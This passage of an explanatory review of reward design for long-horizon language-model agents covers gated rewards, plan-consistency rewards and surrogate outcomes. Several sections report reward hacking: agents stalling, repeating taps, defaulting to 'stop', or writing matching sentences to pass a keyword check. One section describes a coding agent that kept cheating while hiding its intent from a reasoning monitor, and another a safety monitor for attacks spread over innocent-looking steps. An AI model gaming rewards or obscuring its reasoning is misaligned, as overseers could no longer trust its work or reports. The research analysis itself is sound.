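The gate looked somewhat better on a second benchmark, a set of 50 Linux kernel crashes. The share of attempts with a real change rose from 12% to 42% by step 75, although the model fixed none of the crashes. DeepSeek-V3, the model that supplied the examples, solved 16.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems and 8% of the crashes. Repeating the experiment with a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 would be more informative, because the gate would sometimes have successful repairs to reward.

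### Choosing the threshold

Sun and colleagues also tried four outcome-reward thresholds for letting the agent keep its turn rewards. At −2, the agent always kept them, and training collapsed after 75 steps, with the completion and modification rates falling to zero. At −1, it lost them only if it didn't submit, and at 0, it also lost them if it submitted an empty patch. At 10, it kept them only if it solved the problem, and both rates improved more slowly than at −1.

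They conclude that turn rewards can be useful, and the slower progress with a threshold of 10 supports this. At that threshold, the model learned from little more than the outcome reward because it almost never solved a problem. It still learned to submit more often, which suggests that the differences between −2, −1 and 0 in the outcome reward account for part of the gated model's improvement.

The paper's formula removes the agent's turn rewards when the outcome reward is at or below the threshold, but its text describes removing them only when the outcome reward is below it. A failed patch scores exactly 0, so at the main setting this difference determines whether it earns any turn rewards. The descriptions of the four thresholds match only the text, because under the formula a threshold of 10 would remove turn rewards even from a successful repair. A separate gate, which removes the two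 tool rewards when a turn has the wrong format, works only with the formula's rule, because a wrong format also scores exactly 0. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose a rule for each gate.

A strict gate, which gives short-term reward only when the long task succeeds, solves one problem with group-relative training. When every attempt in a group fails, they all get zero short-term reward, so that reward can't change the policy.

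A strict gate also prevents short-term reward from favouring failed attempts in mixed groups. Let O be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let Φ be a short-term reward that is never negative. The gated reward is OΦ. Because O² = O, its covariance with the outcome is

Cov(O, OΦ) = mean(OΦ) × (1 − mean(O))

which can't be negative. The guarantee applies only to the condition that opens the gate. In the main experiment, by the text's rule, any non-empty patch opened it, so the gate protected submitting a patch, whether or not the patch worked.

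A strict gate gives the agent no short-term guidance until it succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, recommends gating rewards for good behaviour but warns about this problem on very hard tasks. It uses a smooth gate that multiplies these rewards by f × σ(f), where f is a correctness score between 0 and 1 and σ is the logistic function. A fully correct answer (f = 1) keeps 73% of the reward for good behaviour, a half-correct one keeps 31%, and a completely wrong one keeps nothing. The practical benefit is that partly correct answers still receive some reward. The account gives differentiability as one reason for preferring a smooth gate, but policy-gradient training doesn't need to differentiate the reward.

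### Tests by other researchers

*ParaAgent* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence for gating. It trains language model agents to call several tools at once and rewards them for planning and carrying out calls in the right order. A gate withholds any positive reward for this unless the outcome is good enough. Without the gate, the agent could earn reward for a consistent plan that left out a required tool.

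Removing the planning and execution reward lowered success by 5.10 and 6.00 percentage points on two benchmarks. On one of them, ToolBench, removing only the gate lowered success even more, so an ungated reward was worse there than no planning and execution reward.

A test on mathematics problems had mixed results. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. When a smaller model received the length reward whether or not its answer was correct, that reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell at first.

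Reducing the weight on length did not work reliably. For the 7-billion-parameter model, lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only for correct answers. Accuracy fell only slightly early in training and then recovered, and changing the weight had a more predictable effect.

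They tested the gate with GRPO and with their own method, GDPO, which standardises each reward separately before adding them. This table gives the unweighted average accuracy on five benchmarks and the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 68.3% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
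| GRPO, gate | 68.3% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, no gate | 68.9% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 70.3% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GRPO, giving the short-term reward only when the long task succeeded improved accuracy on AIME but not on average, and the model still did worse on AIME than before training. With GDPO, the same condition improved both AIME and average accuracy.

The difference may come from how GRPO scales rewards. Suppose only one answer in a group is correct. It earns 1 if it is long and 2 if it is short, and every other answer earns 0. GRPO divides by the spread of total rewards, so the correct answer gets the same advantage whether it is long or short, and the length bonus has no effect. GDPO gives the correct answer twice the advantage if it is short, before a final rescaling across the whole batch.

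Liu and colleagues tested single answers, so their model could not stall over many turns. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found stalling in agents trained to edit video. An automated judge scored the quality of each turn, and training added this process reward to the outcome reward with a fixed weight. The agents reached a limit before delivering a result in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when trained on the outcome reward alone. Late in training, the agents given both rewards kept using tools to gather evidence but often never committed to an edit.

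In that experiment, the researchers remedied this by reducing the weight on the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three types of task, the agents then scored about the same as agents trained on the outcome alone (0.568 against 0.559). On a fourth type, called Fine Cut, they improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only training. Unlike a strict gate, this schedule lets the agent use guidance before it can succeed. But the researchers chose the schedule after seeing the outcome reward start to fall around update 30. A designer with a new task would have to guess the timing or first watch a run fail.

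### Multiplying task and efficiency rewards

*InftyThink+* uses a product in place of a threshold. Its model reasons in up to five rounds during training and writes a summary at the end of each one to carry into the next. A correct answer has a task reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. The efficiency reward falls with the number of rounds n:

efficiency reward = 1 − ((n − 1)/5)²

This gives 1.00 for one round, then 0.96, 0.84, 0.64 and 0.36. Training uses the product of the two rewards.

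Adding the two rewards would be riskier than multiplying them. A wrong answer after one round would earn 1.00, and a correct one after five rounds would earn 1.36. On a problem it can't solve in one round, the model would do better to give up after that round unless five rounds gave it at least a 64% chance of success. If the rewards are multiplied, giving up earns nothing, so trying is always better.

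The product can still encourage the model to stop too soon. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right if it answers after four rounds. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32, and a fifth round would need to raise its chance to 89% to match that. *InftyThink+* presents the product as a way to keep the model from sacrificing accuracy to stop early, but the product does this only when the extra chance of success outweighs the lower efficiency reward.

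The paper compares the product with the task reward alone. These figures are averages over four benchmarks:

| Model and reward | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, task only | 53.96% | 20,020 | 100 s |
| 1.5 billion parameters, product | 50.58% | 10,660 | 48 s |
| 4 billion parameters, task only | 58.71% | 15,690 | 265 s |
| 4 billion parameters, product | 56.66% | 10,320 | 155 s |

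Multiplying the rewards saved a lot of time but lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points. Both models were still more accurate than before reinforcement learning, when they scored 44.06% and 53.67%. The two-to-three-point drop shows how much accuracy was lost by rewarding efficiency. Measuring how much the multiplication helps would also require a model trained on the sum of the rewards.

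When a gate multiplies the other terms in a reward, the weights on those terms can matter as much as the gate. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, gives 0.25 for a correct answer and up to about 0.86 more for matching the steps of a reference solution. A wrong answer can get at most 0.10, for its format, so every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. But once the model usually answers correctly, most differences in reward come from how closely it follows the reference.

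### Rewarding memory for later judgements

Some actions have no value until a later step uses them. An agent's note about a conversation, for example, may matter only several turns later. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, faced this problem when they trained a monitor to block another agent's harmful actions. The monitor has to remember early warning signs because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several steps that each look innocent.

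The monitor is a 4-billion-parameter model with two roles. As the memory manager, it updates a short set of safety notes each turn. As the judge, it reads the notes and approves or rejects the agent's next action. The judge earns 1 for a correct decision and loses 1 for a wrong one. The memory manager's reward for the notes at turn t depends on the judge's decisions from that turn until the last turn, T:

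memory reward = cₜ + γcₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗc_T

Here c is 1 if the judge was right at that turn and 0 otherwise. The memory manager also loses reward for badly formatted or very long notes, but it gets no reward just for writing notes. Unlike a gate, this scheme has no separate short-term reward to withhold.

*When to Memorize and When to Stop* (2026) uses a simpler rule for a model that takes notes while reading long texts. Every update to its notes in an attempt gets the same reward, based on the final answer. The model also earns a reward for stopping after the last piece of evidence it needs, and a format reward only if every output in the attempt has the correct format.

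Wang, Jiang and their co-authors tested how far ahead the memory reward should look:

| Discount factor γ | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 94.4% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 8.3% | 94.4% |
| 0.99 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Giving later decisions a little weight worked best. At the default discount factor, γ = 0.25, a decision three turns later has only 1.6% of the weight of the current one, although the average attack lasted 3.4 turns. The paper attributes the poor result at γ = 0.99 to noise, because distant decisions then count almost as much as immediate ones. Training the memory manager also seemed to help. When only the judge was trained, 12.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 88.9% of the harmless tasks.

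These differences rest on very few cases. The researchers had 247 attack tasks and used 206 for training, which left at most 41 for testing. The attack rates above are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test used 24 attacks. If so, the gap between γ = 0 and the best setting was a single attack.

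## Do rewards for following a plan improve long tasks?

Unlike a strict gate, a reward for keeping to a plan can guide an agent before its first success, because the agent can write down a plan at every step and a program can check it before the task ends. These consistency rewards compare different things:

| Comparison | Example from a support agent | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| The stated next step with the action taken | The agent writes that it will read the error log, then opens the log | The agent's own text and action |
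| A predicted sequence with a reference sequence | The agent predicts that it will read the log, test a fix and reply, as an experienced employee did | A recording of good work |
| A belief with a later observation | The agent believes that the customer has an old version, and the customer confirms it | Evidence that may arrive many steps later |

An agent's actions can match its stated plan perfectly even when both are wrong. A recording or an observation can show that the plan was bad.

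### Matching words to actions

Suppose the ticket company pays a bonus c whenever the support agent does what it said it would do. The agent earns the bonus whether it announces and makes a shallow fix or a thorough one. The shallow fix is worth 1.0 + c and the thorough one 0.7 + c, so the shallow fix keeps its lead of 0.3 whatever the size of c. This kind of reward can't correct a specification failure. It might help an agent that plans well but doesn't carry out its plans.

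Agents that operate phones often have this problem. They look at a screenshot, write a short thought and output an action, such as a tap at certain coordinates. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*. By their measure, the model's action contradicted its thought 59% of the time.

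The measure is a keyword rule, and the training reward uses the same rule. A program searches the thought for signs that the agent intends to type, tap, scroll, press a system button or stop. It also looks for details, such as the text to type or the direction of a swipe. If the action fits, the score s is positive, up to 1. If the thought is too vague to check, s is about 0, and if the action contradicts the thought, s is negative, down to −1. The reward for a step is

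0.85 × match with the recorded correct action + 0.15 × (s + 1)/2

If the correct action is to press the back button, pressing it earns a reward of 1.00 after a thought that fits the action, about 0.93 after a vague thought and 0.85 after a contradictory one. Tapping the screen instead earns at most 0.15, however well the tap fits the thought.

When every attempt in a group is wrong, however, this reward has the same problem as the formatting reward in the software-repair example. If four of eight wrong attempts match the agent's thoughts perfectly and four contradict them completely, standard GRPO gives the consistent ones an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so it reinforces wrong actions that match the agent's thoughts. Hu and colleagues change the advantage calculation by adding two imaginary attempts to each group, with rewards of 0 and 1, and raising the standard deviation to a power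 that depends on its size. With their settings, the consistent attempts get about −0.04 and the contradictory ones −0.67. Training still favours consistent attempts, but it no longer makes their wrong actions more likely.

The researchers tested the agents on 954 ordinary steps and 677 "trap" steps. For each trap, the researchers had covered or altered part of the screen or changed the instruction, so the agent should go back or stop instead of carrying on. The counts in this table are calculated from the reported percentages.

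| Training | Trap steps correct | Ordinary steps correct | Total correct, out of 1,631 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, action reward | 76.8% | 66.1% | 1,151 |
| Standard GRPO, action and consistency | 78.3% | 64.4% | 1,144 |
| Modified GRPO, action reward | 78.6% | 66.4% | 1,165 |
| Modified GRPO, action and consistency | 80.2% | 65.6% | 1,169 |

The consistency reward helped a little on traps and hurt a little on ordinary steps. Overall, it led to seven fewer correct steps under standard GRPO and four more under the modified version. Chance could easily produce differences this small.

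Most of the improvement on traps came from examples. The original model handled 13.9% of traps correctly, which rose to 71.2% after it learned to imitate correct responses, including responses to traps. When Hu and colleagues trained an agent without trap examples, it handled only 16.8% correctly, so rewarding consistency didn't teach the agent when to stop.

Giving consistency more weight did much more harm:

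| Weight on consistency | Trap steps correct | Ordinary steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.6% | 66.4% |
| 0.15 | 80.2% | 65.6% |
| 0.5 | 82.3% | 60.4% |
| 1 | 77.4% | 5.7% |

When consistency was the only reward, the agent chose the right type of action on 98% of trap steps but only 6% of ordinary ones. It had probably learned to say it would go back or stop, and then do so, on almost every screen. That plan is easy to follow because the agent doesn't have to get any coordinates or text right. The paper doesn't examine why this happened, but the result resembles the inaction Li and Shi saw in agents trained on penalties alone.

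All of these figures are for single steps taken from recorded tasks. They don't show whether a more consistent agent finishes more tasks.

### Correcting the plan or the action

Another problem, raised in *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), is that a reward for agreement between plan and action doesn't indicate which one to correct when they differ. If an agent plans to tap the right button but taps the wrong one, it can restore agreement by correcting the tap or by changing the plan to match it. An agent can also earn the reward by following a bad plan. In one of the paper's examples, an agent was told to turn on location access, which was already on. It misread the switch as off, planned to tap it and did so, which turned location access off even though the plan and action agreed.

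Standard GRPO also penalises a good plan when a bad action follows it, because both get the same advantage.

PACT, their alternative, pays no bonus for agreement. It uses a recorded correct action for each step to decide what to change:

| Plan | Action | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Unchanged |
| Right | Wrong | Protect the plan and repair the action |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged, with no pressure to follow the plan |
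| Wrong | Wrong | Unchanged, with no reward for agreement |

A program looks for the plan in the last four sentences of the agent's reasoning. It accepts only plans it can check, such as a tap with explicit coordinates or a scroll in one direction. PACT intervenes if the plan matches the recorded action but the agent's action matches neither.

PACT protects the plan by setting any negative advantage on the plan's tokens to zero. The wrong action and the rest of the reasoning keep their negative advantage.

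To repair the action, PACT keeps the agent's reasoning and puts the recorded action after it. It then adds this term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

w × (log-probability of the agent's action − log-probability of the recorded action)

Reducing this term makes the recorded action more likely after the same plan and the wrong action less likely. The weight w is larger if the wrong action has become more likely relative to the recorded one since the start of training.

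Cai and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to operate phones and another four to operate desktop computers. They tested the agents on whole tasks from AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, and OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. They also used recorded phone tasks to measure how often the phone agents' actions fitted the stated plan. In one setting the agent saw only the overall goal, and in the other it also got an instruction for the current step.

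| Training | AndroidWorld, out of 116 | OSWorld, out of 369 | Consistency, goal only | Consistency, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action reward only | 70 | 151 | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Repair of any wrong action | 71 | 152 | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Repair only after a right plan | 73 | 157 | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| Repair and plan protection (PACT) | 80 | 163 | 89.7% | 87.6% |

On AndroidWorld, the success rate rose from 60.34% with the action reward alone to 68.97% with PACT. That is a gain of ten tasks, based on one trained model per version. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.17, so the AndroidWorld result alone isn't strong evidence. The four versions ranked in the same order on OSWorld, which makes a real effect more plausible.

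Repairing every wrong action led the agent to complete one more task on each benchmark, while its consistency fell by 3.7 and 7.9 percentage points. That gain is too small to count as an improvement, but the drop in consistency clearly didn't ruin the agent's performance. The same version also got much better at tapping a named item on a screen, hitting 481 of 501 targets, up from 460, and PACT did no better than that.

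A smaller test separates agreement from correctness more directly. Cai and colleagues collected 30 screens. On nearly all of them, the original agent had made the right plan but taken the wrong action. The researchers compared PACT with the version that repaired actions but didn't protect plans. Both agents followed their own plans on 24 of the screens, so a reward for agreement would have scored them equally, but PACT's plan was right on 18 of these and the other agent's on 13.

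None of the four versions was trained with a consistency reward, so the experiment doesn't show that PACT works better than such a reward. PACT also requires a correct action for every training step. People can record these for short phone tasks, but in much longer work they often don't know which next step is best.

### Predicting several steps ahead

A reference for a whole sequence can change which policy is best. Suppose the ticket company has recordings of employees making thorough fixes and gives a bonus b for following them. The thorough fix is then worth 0.7 + b, which is more than the shallow fix is worth if b is above 0.3. But if the recordings showed employees making shallow fixes, the bonus would increase the shallow fix's advantage.

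In *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reward TraceR1, a planner with 8 billion parameters, for matching recorded sequences of actions. The planner predicts a series of actions from the current screen and a summary of recent steps. A separate model, the executor, carries out only the first action, and the planner predicts again from the next screen.

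In the first stage of training, nobody carries out the predicted actions. The reward compares them with what happened next in the recording:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

r_t = λ_align × similarity of predicted and recorded action t − λ_rep × repetition up to step t

The program that computes this reward is cruder than the formula. Similarity is 1 if the two actions have the same type and 0 otherwise, so a planned tap on "Delete" gets full credit when the recorded action is a tap on "Save". If the sequences have different lengths, an action can match one up to four places away. The program subtracts 0.15 for each unmatched action in either sequence, rescales the result, and then subtracts 0.1 each time three actions in a row have the same type. With γ at 0.8, the first three steps of a ten-step prediction carry 55% of the weight.

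The repetition penalty was necessary because, without it, the planner repeatedly tapped the same item or called the same tool, which raised its reward but made no progress on the task. Repeated taps probably raised the reward because taps are so common in the recordings that a plan full of them matches many steps by type alone. However, the penalty can also lower the reward for a correct plan, since filling in a form may require three taps in a row.

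In the second stage, the executor carries out the first predicted action. The planner earns a reward of 1 if the resulting coordinates or answer match the recording, and 0 otherwise. This short-term reward accounts for much of the final result. The following success rates use Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking as the executor. OSWorld-Verified is a revised edition of OSWorld.

| Set-up | AndroidWorld | OSWorld-Verified |
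|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 61.4% | 35.6% |
| With planner, first stage only | 57.2% | 36.3% |
| With planner, both stages | 64.8% | 41.2% |

A planner trained only to match sequences made the agent worse on AndroidWorld and barely changed its results on OSWorld-Verified. According to the paper, the plans often relied on tools that didn't exist or actions that couldn't succeed. With both training stages, the planner also raised the score of a smaller executor, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, from 27.4% to 30.9% on OSWorld-Verified.

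Adding a planner also adds a second model, and that alone might help. GPT-4.1, which had none of this training, did slightly better than the trained planner on OSWorld-Verified, reaching 43.2% with the larger executor and 31.6% with the smaller one. The paper doesn't report a comparison of the same 8-billion-parameter model as a planner before and after training, which would isolate the effect of training. It also doesn't report results for a planner trained only in the second stage, which would be needed as well to isolate the effect of matching sequences.

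On AndroidWorld, success rose as the planner learned to predict more steps, then dropped noticeably beyond ten. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty, which accumulates with each predicted step until the reward becomes mostly noise.

The way the program scores mismatches may add to the problem. By the eleventh step, discounting has reduced the credit for a match to about 0.1. A mismatch there still lowers the score by 0.30, because the program deducts points for both the unmatched prediction and the unmatched recorded action, and it doesn't discount those deductions. A wrong prediction about a distant step therefore lowers the planner's score more than a correct one would raise it. The paper doesn't test whether discounting the deductions too would let the planner look further ahead.

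### Checking beliefs against evidence

Recordings cover only situations that someone has already encountered. In a new situation, an agent can still check its beliefs about its surroundings against later observations. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReBel, a reward based on this check.

The paper's example is an agent that thinks a key is in a box, opens the box and finds it empty. If the agent doesn't revise its belief, it may keep searching the same place until it runs out of steps. A reward for the final outcome doesn't show which belief was wrong.

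With ReBel, the agent writes down its beliefs before each action. The designer draws up a list of K statements about the task in advance, and the agent marks each as true or false. After the action, a program compares the beliefs with the next observation:

consistency reward = (m₁C₁ + … + m_K C_K) / (m₁ + … + m_K)

Here mₖ is 1 if the program can check statement k against the observation and 0 if it can't. Cₖ is 1 if the observation supports the agent's belief about that statement and 0 if it contradicts it. Suppose the agent believes that the key is in the box, the drawer is closed and the mug is in the sink. It opens the box, finds it empty and sees that the drawer is closed, but can't see the sink. The program can check two of the three beliefs, and one of those is right, so the agent earns 0.5.

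If the program can't check any belief at a step, that step has no consistency reward, rather than a reward of 0, which would punish the agent for holding beliefs about things it can't see.

Some evidence arrives much later, so the program keeps a list of unchecked beliefs. When the agent sees the sink, the program assigns credit or blame for the agent's belief about the mug directly to the step where the agent wrote it down, so discounting doesn't shrink it. This could assign blame wrongly where other people move things, because a belief that was right when the agent wrote it might look wrong by the time the agent checks it.

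ReBel also groups steps at which the agent held the same beliefs in different attempts, and compares each step with the others in its group to calculate a step-level advantage. It adds half of this to the usual advantage for the whole attempt, which is based on success at the task.

Tang and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The success rates below are averages over three runs, with standard deviations. GiGPO also compares individual steps, but groups them by what the agent observed. The table shows whichever of the two tested GiGPO variants did better on each benchmark.

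| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% ± 3.6 | 56.8% ± 3.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7% ± 1.7 | 67.4% ± 4.5 |
| ReBel | 93.2% ± 4.1 | 75.1% ± 2.7 |

ReBel's lead over GiGPO was largest on ALFWorld's longest type of task, which involves finding and moving two objects. ReBel solved 96.5% of these and GiGPO solved 79.5%. On WebShop, ReBel completed more purchases correctly than GiGPO, but its average score, which gives credit for partly suitable products, was lower (79.8 against 83.5).

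Only ReBel started from a model that had already imitated a few hundred expert attempts. This imitation training doesn't seem to explain ReBel's lead on ALFWorld, where the model solved 3.6% of tasks after imitation alone and 60.9% after further training with GRPO.

A further experiment on ALFWorld added the parts of ReBel one at a time:

| Training | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| GRPO after imitation | 60.9% |
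| Adding written beliefs | 78.1% |
| Adding comparison of steps with equal beliefs | 93.0% |
| Adding the consistency reward | 96.9% |

The consistency reward contributed 3.9 of the 36 percentage points gained, or five of the test's 128 tasks. The paper reports no spread for these runs. Over three runs, the full method averaged 93.2%, almost exactly what the version without the consistency reward scored in this comparison. Writing beliefs down and using them to compare steps clearly helped. Rewarding the beliefs for being right may have helped a little more, but this experiment can't establish that.

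### Predictable failure

A true belief isn't the same as a good result. Suppose the support agent also predicts whether the customer will reopen the ticket and earns η if it is right. After a shallow fix, it does best to predict that the customer will come back, which is right 60% of the time. After a thorough fix, it predicts that the ticket will stay closed, which is right 90% of the time. The values are

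shallow fix: 1.0 + 0.6η

thorough fix: 0.7 + 0.9η

The thorough fix scores higher if η is above 1, but only because its result is easier to predict. A useless fix that also earned 1.0 and failed every time would score 1.0 + η, more than either of the other fixes. A reward for accurate beliefs therefore needs to be combined with an outcome reward.

ReBel could in principle also encourage stalling, as the formatting reward did for the software-repair agent. An agent trained with ReBel can earn consistency reward at every step, and it can make its beliefs easier to get right by staying where it is. At the paper's discount factor of 0.95, perfect consistency scores add up to 15.7 over 30 steps but only 7.4 over nine, before multiplying by the reward's weight. However, the agents' average attempt on ALFWorld shrank from about 29.9 steps to 9.2 during training. The whole-attempt advantage, which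 depends only on success, probably counteracted the incentive to stall.

### The cost to honest reasoning

Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, partly to learn what it intends to do. A consistency reward changes the model's incentives for what it writes there, so it may make the chain of thought less informative.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) showed the danger with a different reward in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During training, they penalised a coding agent whenever another model found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Under heavy optimisation, the agent still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing in its reasoning that it intended to.

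A reward for matching words to actions doesn't create the same motive. An agent that writes "I will skip the failing test" and then skips it earns the consistency bonus. If the designer also penalises the written intention, the agent could keep both rewards by describing the same action in innocent terms. That description would pass the keyword rule, which checks the type of action but not the reasons for it.

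Even without such a penalty, a model could satisfy the rule by ending each thought with a sentence that names its next action. The sentence would be true, but the reasoning before it might have nothing to do with the choice. Hu and colleagues report that their reward raised the share of consistent actions from 71.7% to 82.7% under standard GRPO. Their test uses the same keyword rule as the reward, so it can't distinguish an agent that follows its plans from one that has learned to write matching sentences. The agents rarely avoided the rule by being vague, since with the consistency reward only 1.0% of thoughts under standard GRPO and 2.4% under the modified version were too vague to check.

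PACT also puts some pressure on reasoning, because it penalizes the plan in a failed response unless the plan matches the recording. The agent therefore has a reason to write the expected plan, although PACT checks that plan against a correct action rather than against whatever the agent did.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a practice of hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, the programs and models that score a system's work during training. A developer who follows this practice can't use Hu and colleagues' reward as it stands, because its grader has to read the chain of thought. TraceR1's first stage scores a list of predicted actions, and ReBel's consistency reward depends on a separate block of beliefs, so a grader could score either one without seeing the free-form reasoning.

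Separating the text reduces the pressure but may not remove it. ReBel applies the same advantage to the belief, the thought and the action at each step. If a step scores well because its belief was right, training also reinforces whatever thought came with it. A developer could limit this by applying the consistency part of the advantage only to the belief tokens, much as PACT treats plan tokens separately. But the same network generates both the belief and the thought, so patterns learned in one might still spread to the other.

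One of Cai and colleagues' tests comes close to measuring whether a plan influences the action. They took 23 screens on which the original agent had written a correct plan and then chosen a wrong action. They gave each agent that reasoning and had it produce only the action. PACT chose correctly on all 23. The original agent got 13 right, though it had failed on all of them before. The version that repaired every wrong action got 22 right, although in general use it was the least consistent of the four agents.

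All 23 plans were correct, so an agent could pass the test by ignoring the plan and working out the right action from the screen. A stricter test would swap in a different plan that also works, such as reaching the same page through a menu instead of the search button. If the agent still tapped the search button, its written plan wouldn't be guiding its action, even if the two often agreed.

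## What happens when the long-term outcome is people's later behaviour?

ReBel could check a belief many steps after the agent wrote it down, because the evidence still arrived before the task ended. People's later behaviour usually happens long after the task ends. Spotify, for example, judges a podcast recommendation partly by how many days the listener returns to the show over the next 60. A system trained only on complete 60-day counts would have no data on a new show for two months, but would have to decide every day whether to recommend it.

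Companies have the same problem when they test a change to a website or app. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report the conclusions of a workshop with 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments typically last three days to three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years. In the paper's standard example, a company changes a ranking algorithm and has to use people's behaviour in the first seven days to predict how many will use the service daily in six months. According to the paper, chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a model or its instructions.

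A designer who wants to include people's later behaviour in a reward can wait to observe it, predict it from early signals, or simulate it. Recommender systems mostly predict it, while the main experiments with chat assistants have simulated it.

### When can an early signal replace a late outcome?

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a late outcome. In a heart disease trial, for example, researchers may measure cholesterol instead of waiting to see who falls ill. This works only if the treatment's whole effect on the disease shows up in cholesterol.

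Prentice stated the condition in 1989. Write A for the treatment, S for the surrogate, Y for the late outcome and X for what the researchers knew about each person beforehand. Among people with the same S and X, knowing who received the treatment must not help to predict Y. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) writes this as

A ⊥ Y | S, X

A single early signal rarely captures everything, so Athey and co-authors proposed combining many into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the late outcome:

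μ(S, X) = expected value of Y, given S and X

A company estimates μ from past users whose late outcomes it already has. In a new experiment, it calculates μ for every user from their early signals, averages it within each group, and takes the difference as the long-term effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* lists three assumptions behind this step:

- Users end up in one group or the other at random, at least among those with the same X.
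- Prentice's condition holds in the new experiment.
- The early signals predict the late outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the past data.

A team can break the last of these by trying to raise the surrogate. Suppose engagement on day 7 has always predicted engagement on day 60. If the team starts sending a notification every seven days, day-7 engagement will rise, but it may no longer predict day-60 engagement.

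The ticket example shows what happens when Prentice's condition fails. Suppose the company can't wait for customers to reopen tickets, so the agent asks each customer at closing whether the problem is solved. When human staff handled the tickets, customers who said yes reopened 20% of theirs, and the rest reopened 50%. The company now penalises the agent for predicted reopenings. A shallow fix makes the fault disappear at once, so 90% of customers say yes, but a thorough fix takes a while to work, so only 70% do.

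| Fix | Customers who say yes | Predicted reopenings | Actual reopenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 90% | 23% | 60% |
| Thorough | 70% | 29% | 10% |

The reward is now 1.0 − 0.23λ for the shallow fix and 0.7 − 0.29λ for the thorough fix. The shallow fix scores higher at every positive λ, and its lead grows as λ rises. Training would reduce predicted reopenings while actual reopenings rose, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

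*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways Prentice's condition can fail. One is that the action can affect the outcome without going through the early signals. In the table, for example, the choice of fix affects reopening regardless of what the customer says. Adding signals helps in this case. The prediction would be right if the company also recorded which fix the agent made and had past outcomes for both fixes.

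The other is a hidden cause that affects both the early signal and the outcome. For instance, customers with easy problems are more likely to say they're satisfied and less likely to reopen the ticket, so part of the gap between 20% and 50% reflects how difficult the problem was. An agent that got more customers to say yes by phrasing the question warmly would then get credit for preventing reopenings that it hadn't prevented.

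### Scoring before all the results are in

The simplest surrogate is an early count of the outcome itself. If the company scores each ticket after three days and half of reopenings come later, the smallest λ that works doubles to 1.2, just as it did when half of the customers with a failed fix gave up. If the company knows that only half of reopenings come within three days, it can correct for this by counting each early one twice.

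Doubling the count works only if the delay is the same for both fixes. Suppose a shallow fix hides the fault for a while, so only a quarter of its reopenings come within three days, while all of a thorough fix's reopenings do. The measured rates are then 15% and 10%. The thorough fix earns more reward only if λ exceeds 0.3/0.05 = 6, and above 7 the agent does best to close no tickets. The usable range is therefore 6 to 7, compared with 0.6 to 7 with complete records. If fewer than a sixth of the shallow fix's reopenings came within three days, its measured rate would be below 10% and no λ would make the thorough fix earn more.

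### How often early and late effects disagree

The specialists at the workshop largely agreed that a change which helps in the short run rarely harms in the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early effect on the same measure the company cares about later. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined surrogates at Netflix using A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a service. According to Sigerson and colleagues, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of the experiments Netflix analysed.

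The size of an effect is less stable. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily use rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. In a test of advertising on Pandora, an internet radio service, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

The exceptions matter more for coupling penalties than their number suggests, because many of them concern the quality of what users see. Sigerson and colleagues collected these cases:

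| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
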